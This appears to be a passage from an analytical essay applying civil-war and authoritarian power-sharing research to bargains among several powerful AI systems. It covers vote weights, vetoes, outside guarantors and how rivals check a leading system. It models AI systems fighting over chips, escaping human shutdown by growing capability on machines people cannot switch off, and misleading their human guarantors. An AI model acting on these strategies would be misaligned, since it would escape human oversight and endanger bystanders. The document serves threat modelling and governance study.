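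| Votes of A, B and C | Votes needed | Voting power of A, B and C (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 50, 49, 1 | 51 | 60, 20, 20 |
| 50, 49, 1 | 67 | 50, 50, 0 |
| 50, 49, 1 | 100 | 33, 33, 33 |
| 51, 48, 1 | 51 | 100, 0, 0 |
| 40, 35, 25 | 51 | 33, 33, 33 |

A strong member can therefore still have a reason to fight even when votes match capability. Suppose the 50, 49 and 1 votes equal the three systems' units of capability, and the systems divide resources in proportion to voting power. B gets 20 per cent of the resources. But B would win nearly half of its fights against A, so if fighting destroyed a fifth of the resources, B could expect about 40 per cent of the original total by fighting.

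Choosing different weights can't fully solve this. If a proposal needs more than half of the votes, three members can divide voting power in only four ways: all for one member, half each for two, three-fifths for one and a fifth for each of the others, or a third each. No choice of weights would therefore give A, B and C 50, 35 and 15 per cent of the power. A lottery could do so by picking A's proposal half of the time, B's 35 per cent of the time and C's 15 per cent, provided the losers accepted the draw. The systems could also divide most resources directly and vote only on the rest.

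### Vetoes and separate domains

If every member has a veto, the others can't vote away its share, but the group may struggle to decide anything. If each member objects to one proposal in ten, independently of the others, a group of three passes 73 per cent of its proposals and a group of ten passes only 35 per cent. A member may also block a proposal it doesn't mind, to extract concessions from those who want it.

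How much a veto protects a member depends on what happens when the members don't agree. If the old allocation of chips continues by default, a declining system can keep an outdated share by blocking every change, which gives a rising system a reason to fight. England had a different default after the revolution of 1688. Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) explain in *Authoritarian Power Sharing* that Parliament adopted one-year budgets that did not carry over, so the Crown had to keep cooperating to get money. Access to shared chips could likewise expire every year unless the other systems renewed it. But if renewal required everyone's consent, a single member could leave the group without chips.

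Giving each system its own domain avoids most joint decisions. A system that runs a port doesn't need the others' votes to schedule ships. But its independence is limited if another system runs the power grid and can cut off the port's electricity.

A domain can also give its owner the means to leave the power-sharing arrangement. Iraq's Kurdish region had its own militia, which made it riskier for the central government to break its promises of self-rule. When wars with the United States weakened that government, after 1991 and again after 2003, the region used its militia and institutions to become independent in practice.

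### Evidence from civil wars

Votes may mean little to a party that can't defend itself. In 1977 Robert Mugabe was a leader of the rebels fighting white rule in Rhodesia (now Zimbabwe). He said that year that he would rather control the army and let the white leader, Ian Smith, have every seat in Parliament than have a majority there while Smith controlled the army.

Parties seem to need several kinds of protection at once. Hartzell and Hoddie found that peace was more likely to last when a settlement included more of four forms of power sharing: political, territorial, military and economic. A member that loses a vote may still have its own troops or income. If each of four protections had an independent 30 per cent chance of failing, all four would fail less than 1 per cent of the time. The protections of an AI system might well fail together, since a rival that captured its data centre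 would take its income and defences at the same time.

Hoddie and Hartzell (2003), in *Civil War Settlements and the Implementation of Military Power-Sharing Arrangements*, found that peace had significantly better prospects when the parties fully kept their promises to share military power. But parties that already trust each other may be more likely both to keep such promises and to stay at peace.

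Pospieszna and Schneider (2013) find in *The Illusion of "Peace through Power-sharing"* that the way a war ends influences whether a country adopts power sharing, and that power sharing does not prevent another war. For example, a military stalemate could lead to a generous agreement and also make both sides reluctant to fight again. An agreement between two well-defended AI systems might likewise last because neither system could defeat the other, regardless of the agreement's voting rules.

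The evidence for outside guarantors is more striking. Walter (1997), in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, studied 41 civil wars between 1940 and 1990. Only 20 per cent ended in a negotiated settlement, compared with 55 per cent of wars between states. Walter argues that states can keep their armies after a peace treaty, but the two sides in a civil war have to disband or merge theirs, which leaves each side unable for a time to enforce the agreement or survive an attack.

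The two sides held serious negotiations in 17 of the 41 wars. An outside power guaranteed the settlement in six of these, and all six lasted at least five years. Of the other 11, only two succeeded, in Colombia and Yemen, where neither side had an army of its own that could launch a surprise attack. If guarantees made no difference, the chance of all six guaranteed cases being among the eight successes would be about 0.2 per cent.

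Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but selection is a serious possibility. Suppose half of all settlements are easy and hold 90 per cent of the time, while the rest are difficult and hold 10 per cent of the time. If guarantors backed only the easy ones, 90 per cent of the settlements they backed would hold even if the guarantees had no effect. Walter's best reply is that some settlements failed when the promised protection didn't arrive, even though the parties had already agreed on the terms. In Uganda in 1985, Britain and Canada declined to join a peacekeeping force, and the two sides never carried out their agreement. But Britain and Canada may have declined because they expected the agreement to fail.

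The weakest guarantee was a promise and the strongest was a large army. Walter found that weaker guarantees went with more detailed power sharing, a pattern seen in four of the six cases.

| Settlement | Outside guarantee | Power sharing inside the country |
|---|---|---|
| Sudan, 1972 | The Ethiopian emperor's personal promise | A southern government with its own taxes, and a southern army command drawn equally from north and south |
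| Nicaragua, 1989 | 800 armed Venezuelans and 260 unarmed UN peacekeepers | Self-governing zones for the rebels on 20 per cent of the land |
| Zimbabwe, 1979 | About 1,200 Commonwealth troops | A fifth of the seats in the lower house, and control of the air force, for the white minority |
| Lebanon, 1958 | 14,000 American troops | A cabinet with two members from each side |

If AI systems each keep their own data centre and defences, their agreement resembles a treaty between states, and they may manage without a guarantor. If they pool their chips, they face the same period of weakness as the two sides in a civil war. Walter also found that demands to disarm made rivals more afraid, partly because each assumed that the other could hide weapons. Both felt safer when each could keep weapons that the other could see. AI systems might similarly each keep a visible reserve of chips while they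 pool the rest.

### People as guarantor

As long as people control the hardware, they could guarantee an agreement among AI systems. Walter thinks a guarantor needs its own interest in the agreement, enough force to punish whichever side breaks it, and a visible sign that it will act, such as troops at the places where the rivals gather. People would have an interest in the agreement because a war between the systems could kill them as bystanders. They wouldn't have to be neutral, since Britain's sympathy for the white Rhodesians seems to have made that minority more confident of surviving.

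To punish the strongest system, people would only have to weaken it enough for the others to resist. If A has 60 units of capability and B and C have 40 between them, people must be able to switch off more than 20 of A's units. The guarantee fails once A has more than 40 units on machines that people can't switch off, because it could then lose everything else and still beat its rivals. If A has 5 units on such machines today and doubles them every six months, while its rivals don't grow, it reaches 40 in a year and a half.

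People also have to be willing to use their control. If A runs hospitals and a power grid, switching it off might harm people more than the violation did, and A would know this. People could make their threat more believable by training another system to take over A's work, or by using smaller penalties, such as taking away a tenth of A's chips for a month. They may also disagree with each other. Walter warns that a guarantee from several countries is less credible because any of them may hesitate. Governments with their own AI systems might also each want to protect their own system.

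AI systems may also influence what their guarantor believes. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue in *The Digital Gorilla* that some AI systems already act as centres of power alongside people, states and companies, and they propose checks and balances among these four groups. They treat influence over knowledge and public narratives as forms of power distinct from physical force. Even a system that people could easily switch off might therefore persuade them that it had done nothing wrong. Rival systems could help by reporting violations, but they would have reason to make false accusations, so people would need their own evidence. Their proposal is designed for liberal democracies and doesn't specify how stronger and weaker AI systems should check each other.

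It's also unclear when people could stop acting as guarantors. Walter found that guarantors have to stay until a new government and army are in place. Fighting resumed in Laos and Vietnam after outside forces left. Even a successful settlement can be temporary. In Sudan, the Ethiopian emperor who had backed the settlement lost power in 1974, and war returned in 1983, after the Sudanese government had dismantled southern self-rule. AI systems might never reach a point where guarantors could safely leave, because each upgrade could make one of the systems vulnerable again. People would then have to control the hardware indefinitely or use the time to build institutions that work without them.

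### Sharing power without a guarantor

If people lost that control, the AI systems would have to enforce the agreement themselves. Dictators and their allies are in a similar position, because no independent authority can enforce their bargains. In *Power Sharing and Leadership Dynamics in Authoritarian Regimes*, Svolik (2009) models a dictator who can use the office to gain power at the expense of allies, who try to deter this by threatening a coup. Sharing lasts until the dictator gathers so much power, without the allies noticing in time, that they can no longer carry out the threat.

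Suppose a leading AI system has 50 of 100 units of capability and secretly takes 2 more each month. Its allies could win a revolt until it reaches 60, so they have five months to notice. The leader succeeds 59 per cent of the time if they have a 10 per cent chance of noticing each month, but only 3 per cent of the time if that chance is 50 per cent. The allies may also leave visible gains unpunished if each is too small to be worth a revolt, so they would benefit from agreeing in advance on a limit beyond which they will all act.

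Each ally also needs to know how the leader treats the other allies. In *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics*, Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016) describe a model in which a leader needs help from two allies in two successive crises, but pays them only after the first. Suppose an ally loses 9 units each time it helps, and the leader's survival is worth 10 units to each ally and 20 to the leader. Each ally then needs a payment of 8 units to make helping twice worthwhile, and a leader that pays both has a net gain of 4 units.

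If the allies can't see each other's payments, the leader might pay only one. The unpaid ally would stay out of the second crisis, but a leader with a 70 per cent chance of surviving with one ally could expect 6 units (0.7 × 20 − 8). The allies foresee this and refuse to help even in the first crisis. A parliament, or a shared record of payments, solves the problem because both allies can then abandon a leader that cheats one of them, so the leader benefits from letting them see what it pays.

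With these figures, a shared record helps only if the leader's chance of surviving with one ally is between 60 and 90 per cent. A weaker leader already has too much to lose by cheating, and a stronger one can cheat with little risk, because each ally would rather help it alone than let it fall. An AI system that depended on two others' data centres might accept a shared record for the same reason, but the record would stop protecting the other two systems once the first had enough data centres of its own.

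Removing the leader can also endanger others. In another example from Gehlbach and colleagues, five members have 3, 4, 5, 10 and 20 units of power. As in the earlier model with three systems, any group with more than half of the total can eliminate the rest. The four weaker members have 22 units between them, enough to remove the strongest. But the member with 10 refuses to join, because the other three would then have 12 and could eliminate it next. Nobody joins the strongest member against the others either, because they too could be eliminated next. So if a developer retired the leading AI system, the second-strongest could be in immediate danger. The review compares this to the fall of Lavrentiy Beria, whom other Soviet leaders eliminated after Stalin's death.

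Meng and colleagues argue that sharing benefits is different from sharing power. Saudi Arabia, for example, gives many citizens well-paid government jobs, but this doesn't let them stop the ruler from taking the jobs away. An AI system that lent weaker ones its spare chips would be doing much the same. To share power, it would have to ensure that it would be worse off if it stopped lending them.

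A court or assembly can enforce a power-sharing agreement only if ignoring that body would hurt the leader. Sudan's military promised in 2019 to hold elections within 39 months, but was still in power in 2022. Where institutions are this weak, the weaker side needs force of its own, such as control of the defence ministry. But it can use the same force to overthrow the leader.

AI systems could reduce this danger by sharing mainly defensive capabilities, such as independent power supplies. They could also give B and C a switch that shuts A down only if both use it. If B and C would each independently misuse the switch 10 per cent of the time, they would wrongly shut A down only 1 per cent of the time. But if A could bribe each of them, also independently, 20 per cent of the time, a real violation would go unpunished 36 per cent of the time, because bribing either one is enough to block the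 shutdown.

A weaker party can also punish a leader by leaving. Medieval merchants could hide or move their wealth, so kings gave towns seats in parliaments in return for taxes. An AI system that can take its work to another data centre has similar leverage, unless the leader can easily replace it.

A leader may refuse to share power even if refusing will eventually lead to its overthrow. Suppose sharing gives a leading AI system 60 units of benefit a year with no risk of overthrow, while taking everything gives it 100 units a year but a 20 per cent chance of being overthrown after each year. Sharing is better only if the system expects to last at least seven years, leaving aside the risk of overthrow.

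Leaders are easier to constrain while they are weak. Meng and colleagues contrast Ahmadou Ahidjo, who became Cameroon's first president without broad support and had to share power to avoid a coup, with Félix Houphouët-Boigny of Côte d'Ivoire, who was strong enough from the start to rule without sharing power. AI systems that want to limit a future leader should therefore do so before they know which of them will lead, or at least before the leader's advantage is large.

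### Changing shares as capability changes

If votes and resources follow capability, a rising system gets its larger share without fighting for it. But this also rewards every system for growing at the others' expense.

Suppose two AI systems divide 100 units a year in proportion to what each spends on strengthening itself. Each does best to spend 25 if the other does. Together they spend 50 units and still get equal shares. If they split 50 units equally regardless of strength and divided only the other 50 in proportion to spending, each would spend 12.5.

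Because of the bargaining surplus, shares don't have to match capability exactly. If fighting destroys a fifth of the resources, a system with half of them has no reason to fight until its chance of winning passes 62.5 per cent. The rules could keep an equal division up to that point, and then give the stronger system only slightly more than it could expect from fighting. With a 90 per cent chance of winning, it would get a little over 72 per cent of the resources rather than 90. Small gains in capability would then bring no reward, and large gains would bring less than a division proportional to capability would. But a weaker system that foresaw such a large loss might attack early, so the parties would still need to limit how fast capabilities shift.

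Moving a single vote from one system to another can give the recipient control of every decision when it previously needed an ally. The systems could prevent this by always setting the threshold for passing a decision above the largest member's vote count. If A, B and C had 60, 25 and 15 votes and the threshold were 61, A would still need B or C, although they couldn't pass anything without A.

Changing shares in this way also gives systems a reason to exaggerate their capability, whereas a limit on capability gives them a reason to hide it. Using the same test to set shares and enforce the limit might keep the systems more honest, because a system that exaggerated its capability to gain votes might then have to give up some of its chips to stay within the limit.
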